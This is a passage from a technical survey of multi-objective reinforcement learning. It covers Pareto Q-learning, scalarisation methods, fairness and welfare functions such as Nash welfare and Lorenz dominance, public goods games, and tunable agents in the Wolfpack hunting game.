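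Van Moffaert and Nowé accept that Q-learning with Chebyshev scores is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but they found that it did better than weighted sums in practice. On Deep Sea Treasure, their hypervolume rose from 768 with weighted sums to 957 with Chebyshev scores. Shah and Jeewa used a different reference point, so their hypervolumes are not comparable with these. Their improvement was much smaller, with one extra outcome. The extra treasure was usually the one worth 3, but in some runs it was the one worth 2 or 74. Agents also found some outcomes during training that they later lost.

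The advantage can reverse. Shah and Jeewa ran both scalarisations in Four-Room, a gridworld with three objectives in which an agent collects shapes of different kinds, and the linear version found more solutions, 14 to 11 by one count and 12 to 9 by another. Both versions used 64 combinations of weights, so most of the training runs produced nothing new. Nobody knows the true front of Four-Room, so it is impossible to tell how much both versions missed.

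### Pareto Q-learning

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced, avoids scalarising the estimates at all. Instead of one number for each action in each state, it keeps a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile compromise that is still available after that action. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For every action in every state, keep the average immediate reward vector and, separately, a set of possible future return vectors. The sets start empty.
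2. Choose an action, sometimes at random and otherwise one whose set looks promising.
3. Observe the reward vector and the next state, and update the average immediate reward.
4. Collect the vectors for all actions in the next state, delete those that another vector dominates, and store the rest as the new set of future returns.
5. Whenever the full set for an action is needed, multiply each future vector by γ and add the average immediate reward.

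The start of Deep Sea Treasure shows how this works, with γ = 1 and vectors written as (time, treasure). Moving down reaches the nearest treasure at once, so the set for "down" contains only (−1, 1). Moving right leads to a square 2 to 18 steps from the other nine treasures. From there, the submarine could also turn back for the nearest treasure, but that would give (−2, 1), which is worse than the (−2, 2) available straight below. The algorithm deletes (−2, 1) and adds the first step's reward, (−1, 0), to the remaining vectors. The set for "right" then runs from (−3, 2) to (−19, 124), and the two sets together contain the whole front.

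Ordinary Q-learning moves one old estimate towards one new estimate. When each estimate is a set of vectors, it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one, and the sets keep changing as the agent discovers new routes and better ones displace old ones. Pareto Q-learning avoids this matching by storing immediate and future rewards separately. It averages only the immediate reward and replaces the whole set of future rewards.

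An agent that picks any undominated action in each state may start on one good compromise and switch to another partway through, and the combination can be worse than either. The user therefore chooses a target vector at the start, and the agent tracks what remains of it. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's example with γ = 1, the target is (2.2, 0.4) and the first action yields a reward of (0.2, 0). The agent then looks for an action whose set contains the remaining (2.0, 0.4).

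In their experiment on Deep Sea Treasure, this method recovered all ten outcomes. Shah and Jeewa's version found nine and missed the treasure worth 24, but this seems to be due to discounting. At γ = 0.9, reaching that treasure in 13 steps gives discounted returns of 6.78 for treasure and −7.46 for time. The treasure worth 16 takes only nine steps and gives 6.89 and −6.13, which is better on both. The discounted front therefore has only nine outcomes. Their hypervolume is 801.84, the same figure Shah and Jeewa give for the true front.

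The method was also economical in this small task. It settled after about 60,000 steps in a single training run, while each scalarised agent took about 150,000 and the full set of weightings required eleven runs. However, it has several costs:

- **Memory.** Each entry in the table holds a set that can grow as large as the front. Shah and Jeewa could not use the method in Four-Room because there were too many states and actions.
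- **Tables only.** The 2014 algorithm has no way to generalise between similar states, as a neural network does.
- **Random environments.** If an action can lead to several next states, the algorithm has to estimate their probabilities and combine the sets accordingly.
- **Long tasks.** When an agent can return to the same state again and again, it can choose differently each time, and the number of compromises can grow exponentially.

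Van Moffaert and Nowé also argue that the algorithm converges but do not give a formal proof.

### Tossing a coin between the extremes

An agent can toss a coin before each episode. On heads it follows the policy that yields (10, 0), and on tails the one that yields (0, 10). Its average reward is (5, 5), which dominates the (4, 4) from the policy that no weights could select. This answers the whole criticism of weighted sums, at least for someone who cares about average reward, because the policy they cannot select is not worth selecting.

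The same applies to Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine that tosses a fair coin to choose between the nearest and farthest treasures averages a value of 62.5 in ten steps, which is better than reaching the treasure worth 50 in 14 steps. The last column of the table above gives the average value from a biased coin that takes the same average number of steps as each treasure. Once random policies are allowed, the eight treasures in the middle are no longer on the front, and mixing the two found with the weighted sum is enough to produce the new front.

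Röpke defines the convex coverage set as the outcomes that no such mixture dominates. It always contains a best outcome for anyone with linear preferences. If mixtures are acceptable, mixing its members also gives the full Pareto front.

An ordinary policy that randomises in each state can achieve the same average returns as tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies. Returns are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, a fact that also appears in the proof by Lin and colleagues. If these frequencies are averaged across two policies, some policy has exactly the averaged frequencies, because it can choose actions in each state with the matching probabilities. Its return is then the average of the two original returns. Any point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is therefore also achievable, so the set of achievable outcomes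 is convex.

With finitely many states and actions, this set has flat sides and corners, as in a matrix game, and deterministic policies reach all the corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) constructs the front by following the edges between neighbouring policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with positive weights if the agent can use stochastic policies. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) also study convexity and Pareto optimality.

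The result holds only if the agent sees the full state and can set its action probabilities freely in each state, which a small neural network may not be able to do. All objectives must also use the same discount factor, and the user must judge a policy by its average return. In a game, the other agents' policies must stay fixed.

Even when these conditions hold, weights are a poor way to control the agent. With equal weights, every mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 5, so the weights cannot set the odds of the coin, just as k could not set how often to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The designer has to set the odds separately or use a rule that rewards balance. Under a rule that maximizes the smaller of the two average rewards, a fair coin toss scores 5, (4, 4) scores 4 and the extremes score 0. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026)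 points out more generally that searching only deterministic policies can miss the best solution under rules of this kind.

### When a good average is not enough

Tossing a coin to choose between two policies is a bad idea when each episode matters by itself. Van Moffaert and Nowé give a medical example in which one treatment is very effective but has severe side effects, and another is mild but does little. Randomising between them may look fine on average across many patients, but each patient gets one of two treatments that might both be unacceptable. A moderate treatment could be the right choice even if the average of the other two is better on both effectiveness and side effects.

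The number of repetitions also matters. Cassimon and colleagues contrast a traffic signal policy, which runs many times and should do well on average, with a search for a neural network design, which someone runs only once. If an agent and its partner meet every day, tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) will give each of them about 5 per day on average, but if they meet only once, one of them will get nothing. The user applies a utility function to the average outcome in the repeated case but averages the utility of each possible outcome in the single case, a distinction that also matters for fair allocation.

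Instead of randomising, an agent can alternate between the two policies. This also averages (5, 5), and the partner knows when its turn will come. However, the agent has to remember whose turn it is, and each episode is still as lopsided as before. If lopsided episodes are unacceptable, policies in the concave region are worth considering, and the designer needs a method that can find them.

### Does one scalar reward suffice?

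The limits of weighted sums are part of a larger dispute about whether an agent ever needs more than one reward. *Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argued that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) countered that some problems call for explicitly multi-objective agents.

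In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues concede to advocates of a single reward that the user ultimately gets a scalar utility from a policy, and that the agent should ultimately maximise this utility. But they argue that it may be impossible, undesirable or infeasible to write the problem with a single objective at the time of training.

The examples above give some support to both sides, because weighted sums fail in them but other scalar rewards work. A designer who already knows that (4, 4) is the right outcome can give the agent a reward of 1 for it and 0 for anything else. A scalar reward can also solve the junction problem if the agent remembers its totals and receives a single reward at the end based on the Chebyshev score.

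A preference for balanced averages is harder to express. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to either outcome alone, because both parties do equally well over time. If the reward depends only on what happens within one episode, the expected score of the coin toss lies between the scores of the two outcomes. It can tie with the better one but never beat it, so no such reward can make the agent strictly prefer the coin toss to both.

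## Public goods and fair allocation: utilities that are not weighted sums

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. Each of n players starts with the same number of coins and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all players, including those who kept their coins. With four players, 4 coins each and m = 2, everyone ends up with 8 coins if all contribute and 4 if nobody does. If only one player keeps its coins, it ends up with 10 and the others with 6.

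A player who contributes a coin gets m/n of it back, so it loses 1 − m/n. Each of the other n − 1 players gains m/n. A player with relative weight k on each of the others therefore contributes when

$$k\,(n-1)\,\frac{m}{n} > 1-\frac{m}{n}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k > \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

For n = 4 and m = 2, the threshold is 1/3, whatever the other players do. The game is a social dilemma when m is between 1 and n, and the threshold then lies between 0 and 1.

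If m stays at 2, the threshold rises with group size, from 1/3 with four players to 0.44 with ten, because each player gets back less of its own contribution. If each contributed coin instead always pays half a coin to every player, the threshold is 1/(n − 1), which falls to 1/9 with ten players because each contribution helps more people.

### The public good as a separate reward

A single weight is enough to describe the agent's choice in this game. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, studied what happens when the utility is not a weighted sum. They split each player's reward into a collective component, which is its share of the multiplied pot, and an individual component, which is the coins it kept. If $g^C$ and $g^I$ are the returns on the two components, the player's utility is

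$$u = (g^C)^{\beta} + g^I.$$

The player itself receives the collective component, and at β = 1 the utility is just the player's own return. The component is therefore not a social reward in the sense of the previous sections, although it depends on what everyone contributes. Extra weight on it still has the same effect as concern for others, because everyone gets the same share. Multiplying it by w leads to the same choices as putting a relative weight of k = (w − 1)/(n − 1) on each other player's return.

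Orzan and colleagues call agents with β below 1 risk-averse and those with β above 1 risk-seeking. They apply the exponent only to the collective component because they see a contribution as a risky investment whose result depends on the multiplier and the other players. The table gives a player's utility in a two-player game with 4 coins each and m = 1.5.

| Player and partner | Coins from the pot, coins kept | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
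|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 6, 0 | 2.45 | 6 | 36 |
| Only the partner contributes | 3, 4 | 5.73 | 7 | 13 |
| Only the player contributes | 3, 0 | 1.73 | 3 | 9 |
| Neither contributes | 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A player does better by keeping the coins at β = 0.5 and β = 1, and by contributing at β = 2, whatever the partner does. When β is between about 1.12 and 1.26, each player prefers to match the other's choice, so mutual contribution and mutual defection are both stable, as in the stag hunt.

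The exponent affects how much the pot matters as well as the player's attitude to risk. Squaring turns a share of 6 into 36, so β = 2 makes the pot much more important even when the player knows exactly what its share will be. This effect depends on the units. If the designer counted in tens of coins, the shares of 6 and 3 would become 0.6 and 0.3, squaring would shrink them, and the player with β = 2 would keep its coins.

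A high β can also make agents contribute when this leaves everyone poorer, so more cooperation in these experiments doesn't always mean a better result for the group. At m = 0.5, two players who both contribute end up with 2 coins each instead of 4. Yet a player with β = 3 still contributes if its partner contributes with probability above about 0.6.

### Training with an uncertain multiplier

Orzan and colleagues trained a pool of 20 agents. For each game, they drew a multiplier m between 0.5 and 6.5 and picked four agents at random to play ten rounds. With four players, contributing is wasteful when m is below 1, a dilemma when m is between 1 and 4, and in each player's own interest when m is above 4. The agents saw the multiplier and the others' previous actions. In half the experiments, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the multiplier that each agent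 saw.

Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of Q-learning. The network estimated the collective and individual returns of each action separately, and the agent chose the action whose two estimates gave the highest utility. The results are averages over 20 runs:

- **β = 1.** Without noise, agents learned to contribute when m was above 4 and to keep their coins when it was below 1, with mixed behaviour in between. Noise increased cooperation when m was below 4.
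- **β = 0.5.** Agents mostly kept their coins in all the games, with or without noise, even when contributing would have earned them more.
- **β = 2 or more.** Cooperation rose sharply in every game. At β = 2 and m = 0.5, agents settled on neither action.

The effect of noise makes sense because each agent learns one policy for the whole range of games. An agent that sees a multiplier of 3 may be in a game where contributing is worthwhile or in one where it isn't. Cooperation learned in the first kind of game therefore carries over to the second, which is a mistake when the true multiplier is 0.5.

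The researchers also gave each agent a different β, drawn from a normal distribution around 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and no noise, cooperation broke down at m = 3.5 and 6.5, while defection persisted at 0.5 and 1.5. So a population that is risk-neutral on average can fail to cooperate even when cooperation is in everyone's interest. Wider distributions led to more cooperation in all the games.

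They also calculated the price of anarchy, which is the best total utility divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For β below 0.5 it is 1, the best possible value, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium and also has the highest total utility. This holds even when m is 3 and contributing would triple the group's coins. The measure uses only the agents' utilities, so it can't show when maximizing those utilities leaves the group with less wealth.

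### The utility of the average and the average utility

As the previous section noted, a designer can apply a utility to the average return or to the return of each episode. The two options are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big],$$

where **R** is the return vector of one episode. The literature calls the first the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that the order makes no difference for a linear utility but that the two can favour different policies when the utility is non-linear.

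Take the product of two people's returns as the utility, and compare the alternating policy from the previous section with a steady (4, 4).

| Policy | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |

The right criterion depends on whether people can wait for their turn. Someone who gets no dessert this week can have two next week, but a surplus of electricity tomorrow does little to help a district that has none today.

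The distinction also affects what "risk-averse" means in the public goods experiments. Orzan and colleagues chose the utility of the average because their agents interact repeatedly. Under that criterion, a certain share of 6 and an even chance of 0 or 12 have the same utility for every β, so the exponent expresses no attitude to this kind of risk. (Their implementation actually averages utilities as an approximation. They describe the result as a lower bound, which is right for β below 1, but for β above 1 it is an upper bound.)

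*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can arise in a game with no randomness of its own. Two agents on the same team each choose a or b and receive the same pair of rewards, one for each objective. The team gets (1, 1) if both choose a and (5, 5) if both choose b. If they choose differently, it gets (11, 0) or (0, 11), depending on who chose a. A fair coin toss between the two unequal outcomes averages (5.5, 5.5), which scores 30.25 on average returns and beats the 25 from (5, 5). If each episode is scored separately, the coin toss scores 0. The agents also need to share the coin. If each tossed its own coin, they would sometimes both choose a, and the score on average returns would fall to about 18.

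The exact formula also matters under the per-episode criterion. The product and its square root rank certain outcomes in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose one policy yields (1, 1) or (7, 7) with equal probability, and another always yields (4.5, 4.5). The average product is 25 for the gamble and 20.25 for the steady policy, so the gamble ranks higher. With the square root, the gamble averages 4 and the steady policy 4.5, so the steady policy ranks higher. A designer who uses the plain product to protect people from bad episodes may therefore encourage some gambles.

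### Sum, minimum, product and Lorenz dominance

The product is one possible way to define social reward when an agent serves several people. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) motivates the problem with the example of a delivery company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some places gets worse. When the engineers increase the reward for deliveries to those places, the agent starts to neglect others.

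A welfare function combines everyone's returns into one number. The table compares three welfare functions on four outcomes for two people, and no outcome Pareto-dominates another.

| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Product | Lorenz vector | On the Lorenz front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | 13 | 1 | 12 | (1, 13) | yes |
| (7, 3) | 10 | 3 | 21 | (3, 10) | yes |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 | (4, 8) | yes |
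| (2, 8) | 10 | 2 | 16 | (2, 10) | no |

The sum selects (12, 1), the minimum selects (4, 4) and the product selects (7, 3). Economists call the product, or its nth root for n people, Nash welfare. The root is the geometric mean of the returns.

Fan and colleagues say a welfare function should rise if one person gains and nobody loses, and should not depend on who gets which return. A stronger condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires welfare to rise when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off one, as long as the giver doesn't end up worse off than the recipient. If the second person in (2, 8) gives one unit to the first, the result is (3, 7). The sum stays at 10, so it fails this condition, while the product rises from 16 to 21. The minimum fails the first property because it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, so designers often break ties by comparing the next-lowest return.

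These rules also differ in k, how much a unit of someone else's reward counts relative to a unit of the agent's own. For the sum, k is always 1. For the product, or Nash welfare, k is the agent's return divided by the other person's, so it is 12 at (12, 1) and about 2.3 at (7, 3). Nash welfare gives more weight to whoever has less, and the designer doesn't have to choose the weight in advance.

The product is also unaffected by the units used for each person's return. Suppose the second person's returns are recorded in cents instead of euros. The sum now selects (2, 8), because the second person's numbers are a hundred times larger. The minimum selects (12, 1), the worst outcome for the second person. The product still selects (7, 3), because every option's product is multiplied by 100.

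However, the product rule depends on where zero is set. If the designer adds 10 to every return, the product selects (12, 1), as the sum does. Negative returns are also a problem because two of them have a positive product, so a naive product could reward making both people worse off. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as getting nothing, and this decision affects how much inequality the rule allows.

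Lorenz dominance compares outcomes without choosing a single welfare function. An outcome's Lorenz vector is the list of running totals of its returns, added from lowest to highest. Its first entry is the worst-off person's return, and its last is the group's total. One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. In the table, (7, 3) Lorenz-dominates (2, 8) because the totals are equal and the worst-off person gets more.

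The Lorenz dominance test can leave very unequal outcomes on the front. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) compares (8, 0) with (3, 4). Their Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates. (8, 0) stays on the front because its total is larger, even though one person gets nothing.

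### Q-learning for Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues adapted Q-learning to maximise Nash welfare in each episode. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a vector for each action in each state, with an estimate of every user's future return. It works as follows:

1. Start each episode with a tally of zero for every user.
2. For each action, add the estimated future returns, discounted back to the start of the episode, to the tally. Choose the action with the highest Nash welfare for the total, or occasionally a random action.
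3. In the next state, find the action whose future returns have the highest Nash welfare on their own. Move the estimate for the action just taken towards its immediate reward plus γ times those returns.
4. Add the discounted reward to the tally.

The tally is necessary because the fairest action depends on who has already received what. Suppose chance gives one unit of reward to one of three users, and the agent then gives one unit to each of two users. If the agent remembers who was lucky, it can serve the other two, so everyone gets 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Without memory, it serves the right pair only a third of the time and otherwise leaves someone with nothing, which makes Nash welfare 0. Expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/3, or 1/n with n users. Chebyshev scalarisation had the same problem at the junction in the previous section.

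The algorithm is still an approximation, because step 3 doesn't use the tally. The stored vectors describe what an agent without memory would go on to receive, and Fan and colleagues treat them as a low estimate of what is achievable. Their proof that the estimates converge relies on a lemma that appears to be false, namely that an update always brings two different tables closer together. Suppose one table contains (1, 4.01) and (4, 1) for some state, and another contains (1, 4) and (4, 1.01). Corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01, but the algorithm selects (1, 4.01) from the first table and (4, 1.01) from the second, and the entries of these vectors differ by 3. The proof therefore doesn't establish convergence, though the algorithm may still converge in practice.

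Maximising Nash welfare over an episode is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result in general unless P = NP. This holds even when the environment has no randomness. Fan and colleagues prove it by turning a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a decision process. The agent sees one item at a time and chooses who gets it, so maximising Nash welfare over the episode is the same as finding the best division.

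The difficulty comes from requiring a fair result every time. If only the average returns must be fair, the problem is much easier, and efficient algorithms for it exist. Randomising makes indivisible items divisible on average, so the achievable averages form a convex set, as in the previous section. Any local maximum of the geometric mean on this set is also a global maximum.

### Taxi and resource gathering

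Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm in two gridworlds, using episodes of 10,000 steps and averaging the results over 50 runs. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time and earns a separate reward for each route. They compared the algorithm with three alternatives: the best weighted sum they could find, the same learned table without the tally, and a mixture that switched between policies that each specialised in one route.

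Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. The weighted sum had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no weights made the taxi serve every route. The version without the tally did worse than the full algorithm on both measures. To serve the routes fairly, it had to drive a long loop through all of them, while the full algorithm could serve one route for a while and then move on to another.

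The mixture came close to the best result. It switched policies every 227 steps, an interval the researchers found by search, so every route got its turn within a single episode rather than across episodes. The per-episode criterion therefore allows turn-taking if an episode is long enough.

In the second gridworld, the agent collected gold, gems and swords that appeared at random and could disappear. The mixture's total was close to Welfare Q-Learning's, but its Nash welfare was clearly lower because an agent specialising in gold ignored swords right next to it. The agent trained on a weighted sum neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent collected roughly the same mix as before.

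### When the welfare function is undecided

Officials who agree that a policy should be fair may still disagree about how to measure it. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a small set of policies that works well for a whole family of welfare functions. The family consists of the generalised means of N positive returns:

$$f_p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

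At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. It approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0 and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Lower values of p put more emphasis on the worst off. In the table of four outcomes, (12, 1) is best when p is above about 0.43, (4, 4) is best when it is below about −1.6, and (7, 3) is best in between.

A portfolio has quality α if, for every p up to 1, some policy in it achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. In the example, the portfolio of all three outcomes has quality 1. The outcome (7, 3) alone has quality 0.75, because its minimum is 3 out of a possible 4 and its average is 5 out of a possible 6.5.

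The method starts at a low p and finds the best policy there. It then raises p until that policy might fall below the required quality, trains a new one, and repeats until it reaches p = 1. The best achievable welfare never falls as p rises, and over the whole range it grows by at most a factor of κ, the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. A new policy is needed only after this welfare has grown by a factor of 1/α. The size of the portfolio is therefore at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), a bound that doesn't depend on the number of people.

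Kim and colleagues tested this on a taxi task, a simulated allocation of disaster aid to twelve clusters of neighbourhoods, and a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. The programme sends mothers weekly voice messages, but health workers can call only some of them directly. The last column gives the quality of a portfolio of the same size based on random values of p.

| Task | Policies | Quality | Quality with random p |
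|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 |
| Health programme | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 |
| Health programme | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Having a few policies was therefore nearly as good as having the best one for every p. But in all three tasks the method chose from a fixed collection of trained policies, so "best" means best in that collection. The search also had to solve for the best policy 43 times to find the four policies in the disaster task. A version that solved for only four values of p reached 0.921.

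Lorenz dominance is another way to shorten the list. Michailidis and colleagues used it to plan public transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam. The agent extends a line across a grid, and each reward is the share of one group's travel demand that the line meets. The experiments used between two and ten groups, based on house prices. Pareto Conditioned Networks, described in the previous section, learn by imitating their own best episodes. The researchers modified them to imitate episodes near the Lorenz front instead.

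In Xi'an, the original method returned fewer than ten policies with up to three groups but more than sixty with ten groups. The Lorenz version stayed below ten throughout. It also scored higher on a measure that combines the total with equality, as its design would suggest. With many groups it also covered the Pareto front better, although it wasn't designed to, because the original method had too many compromises to learn. All methods were trained for only 30,000 steps, and a longer run might narrow the gap.

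An adjustable version has a parameter λ that ranges from 0, which gives ordinary Lorenz dominance, to 1, which only sorts the returns before comparing them. At λ = 1, (4, 2) still eliminates (1, 3), but (2, 8) is back on the front in the table above. Planners can loosen the fairness requirement gradually by raising λ, without choosing a weight for each group.

### Fairness in every run with several agents

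A single agent can easily keep the tally used in Welfare Q-Learning, but a member of a team may not know what the others have already delivered. Chouaki and colleagues study teams whose members all receive the same reward vector, with one entry for each objective, such as serving a particular type of household. Fairness here means balance between the objectives rather than between the agents.

In the Dec-EUPG method, each agent chooses actions based on what it has observed and the team's rewards so far. At the end of an episode, it makes the actions it took more likely if the product of the team's total returns was high. Because the product is calculated separately for each episode, an agent gets no credit for unequal returns that average out well across episodes.

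In one task, three agents deliver supplies to three types of household and can serve nine households in total. A division of (3, 3, 3) scores 27, (4, 3, 2) scores 24 and (4, 4, 1) scores 16. Dec-EUPG averaged about 25, from which Chouaki and colleagues conclude that its allocations must be fair. But the same average could come from a third of the episodes scoring 27 and the rest 24, so it shows only that at least a third were perfectly balanced. Checking that every run was fair would require the distribution of scores.

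They also trained agents with an ordinary algorithm that received the product as a single reward at the end of each episode. It learned nothing useful, probably because of the credit assignment problem.

Dec-EUPG needs the team's full tally at every step, which deployed agents may not have. In a second version, each agent keeps its own tally and exchanges it with any teammate within range. In a gathering task with two agents and three objectives, this version did worse than the one with the full tally but better than one with no tally. Both versions learn only from fresh episodes and need millions of steps, and Chouaki and colleagues say Dec-EUPG can handle only a limited number of agents and objectives.

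## Wolfpack: one network trained for many weightings

The portfolios of Kim and colleagues let a user choose among several trained policies. Another option is to train one neural network that takes the weights on the objectives as inputs. The user can then change the behaviour of this preference-conditioned network by changing those inputs, without retraining it.

O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021), in *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves hunt prey together or alone. They wanted designers to be able to adjust an agent's level of cooperation after training. A competitive partner may exploit an agent that always cooperates, and an agent that always competes may miss the gains from working with a cooperative partner.

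### How a tunable agent learns

The method comes from Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They build simulations for training people, and wanted opponents that an instructor could adjust to suit each student. Their agent is a deep Q-network, as in the public goods experiments, with the weights as an extra input. As O’Callaghan and Mannion apply it, training works as follows:

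1. At the start of each episode, draw a set of weights at random and keep it until the episode ends.
2. At each step, feed the image of the grid and the weights into the network, which estimates a value for each action. Take the action with the highest value, or sometimes a random one.
3. Use the weights to turn the reward vector into a single number.
4. Store the state, action, reward, next state and weights in the replay memory, a store of recent experience.
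5. After the episode, train the network on a random sample from the memory.

The memory has to include the weights because the same event can be worth a lot under one weighting and nothing under another. Without the weights, the network would receive contradictory examples. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) also fed the weights into a Q-network, for problems where the importance of the objectives changes over time. They added a replay memory that keeps diverse experience.

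Källström and Heintz tried their method in a small gridworld where the agent collects green, red and yellow items. A second agent, with fixed behaviour, collects the red ones. One of the tunable weights, from −20 to 20, applies to every item the other agent collects, so it sets a social reward in the sense used so far. The table shows how many of the three red items the tunable agent took on average, alongside the averages for agents trained separately for each weighting.

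| Setting | Weight on own red items | Weight on the other agent's items | Red items taken, tunable agent | Red items taken, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 20 | −20 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Cooperative | 20 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Fair | 15 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generous | 0 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

For red items, the relative weight k is −1 in the competitive setting and 1 in the cooperative one. An agent with k = 1 gets the same reward whichever agent collects a red item, but it collected an average of 0.69 itself, presumably because every extra step carries a penalty. With k = −1, it collected about twice as many, to keep them from the other agent.

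### Wolfpack with four rewards

In Leibo and colleagues' original Wolfpack, a capture rewards every wolf within a certain distance of the prey, and the reward is larger if both wolves are there. The idea is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. O'Callaghan and Mannion replaced this single reward with four signals.

| Event | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −1 | 0.005 |
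| Hitting an obstacle or the edge of the grid | −1 | 0.025 |
| Lone capture: the wolf catches the prey with no other wolf nearby | 1 | 0 to 0.97 |
| Team capture: the wolf and another wolf are both near the prey when one of them catches it | 1 | 0.97 minus the lone-capture weight |

"Near" means within three squares, counting horizontal and vertical moves. The grid has 16 × 16 squares and several obstacles. The prey moves at random. An episode ends with a capture or after 150 steps.

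Each wolf has its own network and treats the other wolf as part of the environment. The network receives the last three images of the whole grid, with its own wolf in blue and the other in green. The two wolves trained together for 80,000 episodes. For each episode, the researchers drew each wolf's lone-capture weight separately from the values 0, 0.2425, 0.485, 0.7275 and 0.97.

### How the weights changed the hunt

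After training, the researchers ran 250 episodes for each combination of weights. Wolves with a high weight on lone captures each rushed at the prey. Wolves with a high weight on team captures usually met first, then approached the prey together, often from different sides of an obstacle. When both wolves had the same weights, the rates of team and lone captures correlated strongly with their respective weights.

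Raising the team weight of only one wolf also increased team captures. O'Callaghan and Mannion attribute this to drawing each wolf's weights separately in training, so that each network learned alongside a partner whose weights could differ from its own.

The networks also responded sensibly to weights not used in training. These weights all lay between the five training values, so the test does not show whether the networks can handle weights outside that range.

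With a weighted sum on Deep Sea Treasure, behaviour switched abruptly from one treasure to another as the weights changed. A simple calculation suggests why behaviour can change more gradually in Wolfpack. Suppose a wolf can catch the prey alone now or wait for its partner and make a team capture later, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.005 per step. With equal weights on lone and team captures, the wolf should not wait. With weights of 0.40 on lone and 0.57 on team captures, it should wait up to 17 steps, and with weights of 0.2425 and 0.7275, up to 50. The animals start in random places, so the necessary wait differs between episodes, and each increase in the team weight makes waiting worthwhile in a few more episodes.

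The researchers then added a third wolf, although the networks had never received an image with two green squares. Team captures still became more common as the team weight rose. Captures with all three wolves nearby were rarer than those with two. *Tunable Behaviours in Sequential Social Dilemmas using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a shorter account of the study, says this is because the wolves had trained only in pairs and a third wolf brought no extra reward.

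For comparison, O'Callaghan and Mannion trained agents with fixed weights, one fully cooperative and one fully competitive. The cooperative agent did surprisingly badly when paired with a copy of itself, because the two wolves often moved onto the same square, where only one was visible. Both copies then received an image with no partner in it and chose the same moves until time ran out. When the researchers instead paired agents from separate training runs, the problem disappeared, and the fixed agents captured slightly more than the tunable ones in every match-up. Without this check, the tunable agents would have looked much better for a reason unrelated to tuning.

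### Was it a social dilemma?

The version of Wolfpack that O'Callaghan and Mannion used was not a social dilemma by their own measurements, although they describe it as one. They let fully cooperative and fully competitive wolves play each other and used the capture rates as payoffs. Cooperating gave the higher payoff against either type of partner, so wolves had no reason to defect out of greed or fear. They acknowledge this and point out that Leibo and colleagues had also found some reward settings without a dilemma. Other settings of the original game produced social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma.

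The new reward scheme favours cooperation from the start, because a team capture rewards both wolves and a lone capture rewards only one. Two competitive wolves can therefore average at most 0.5 captures each per game, while two cooperative wolves can average 1 each. The prey's random movement may also matter. O'Callaghan and Mannion suggest that a prey trained to escape would be very hard for one wolf to catch and could change the relationship between the wolves.

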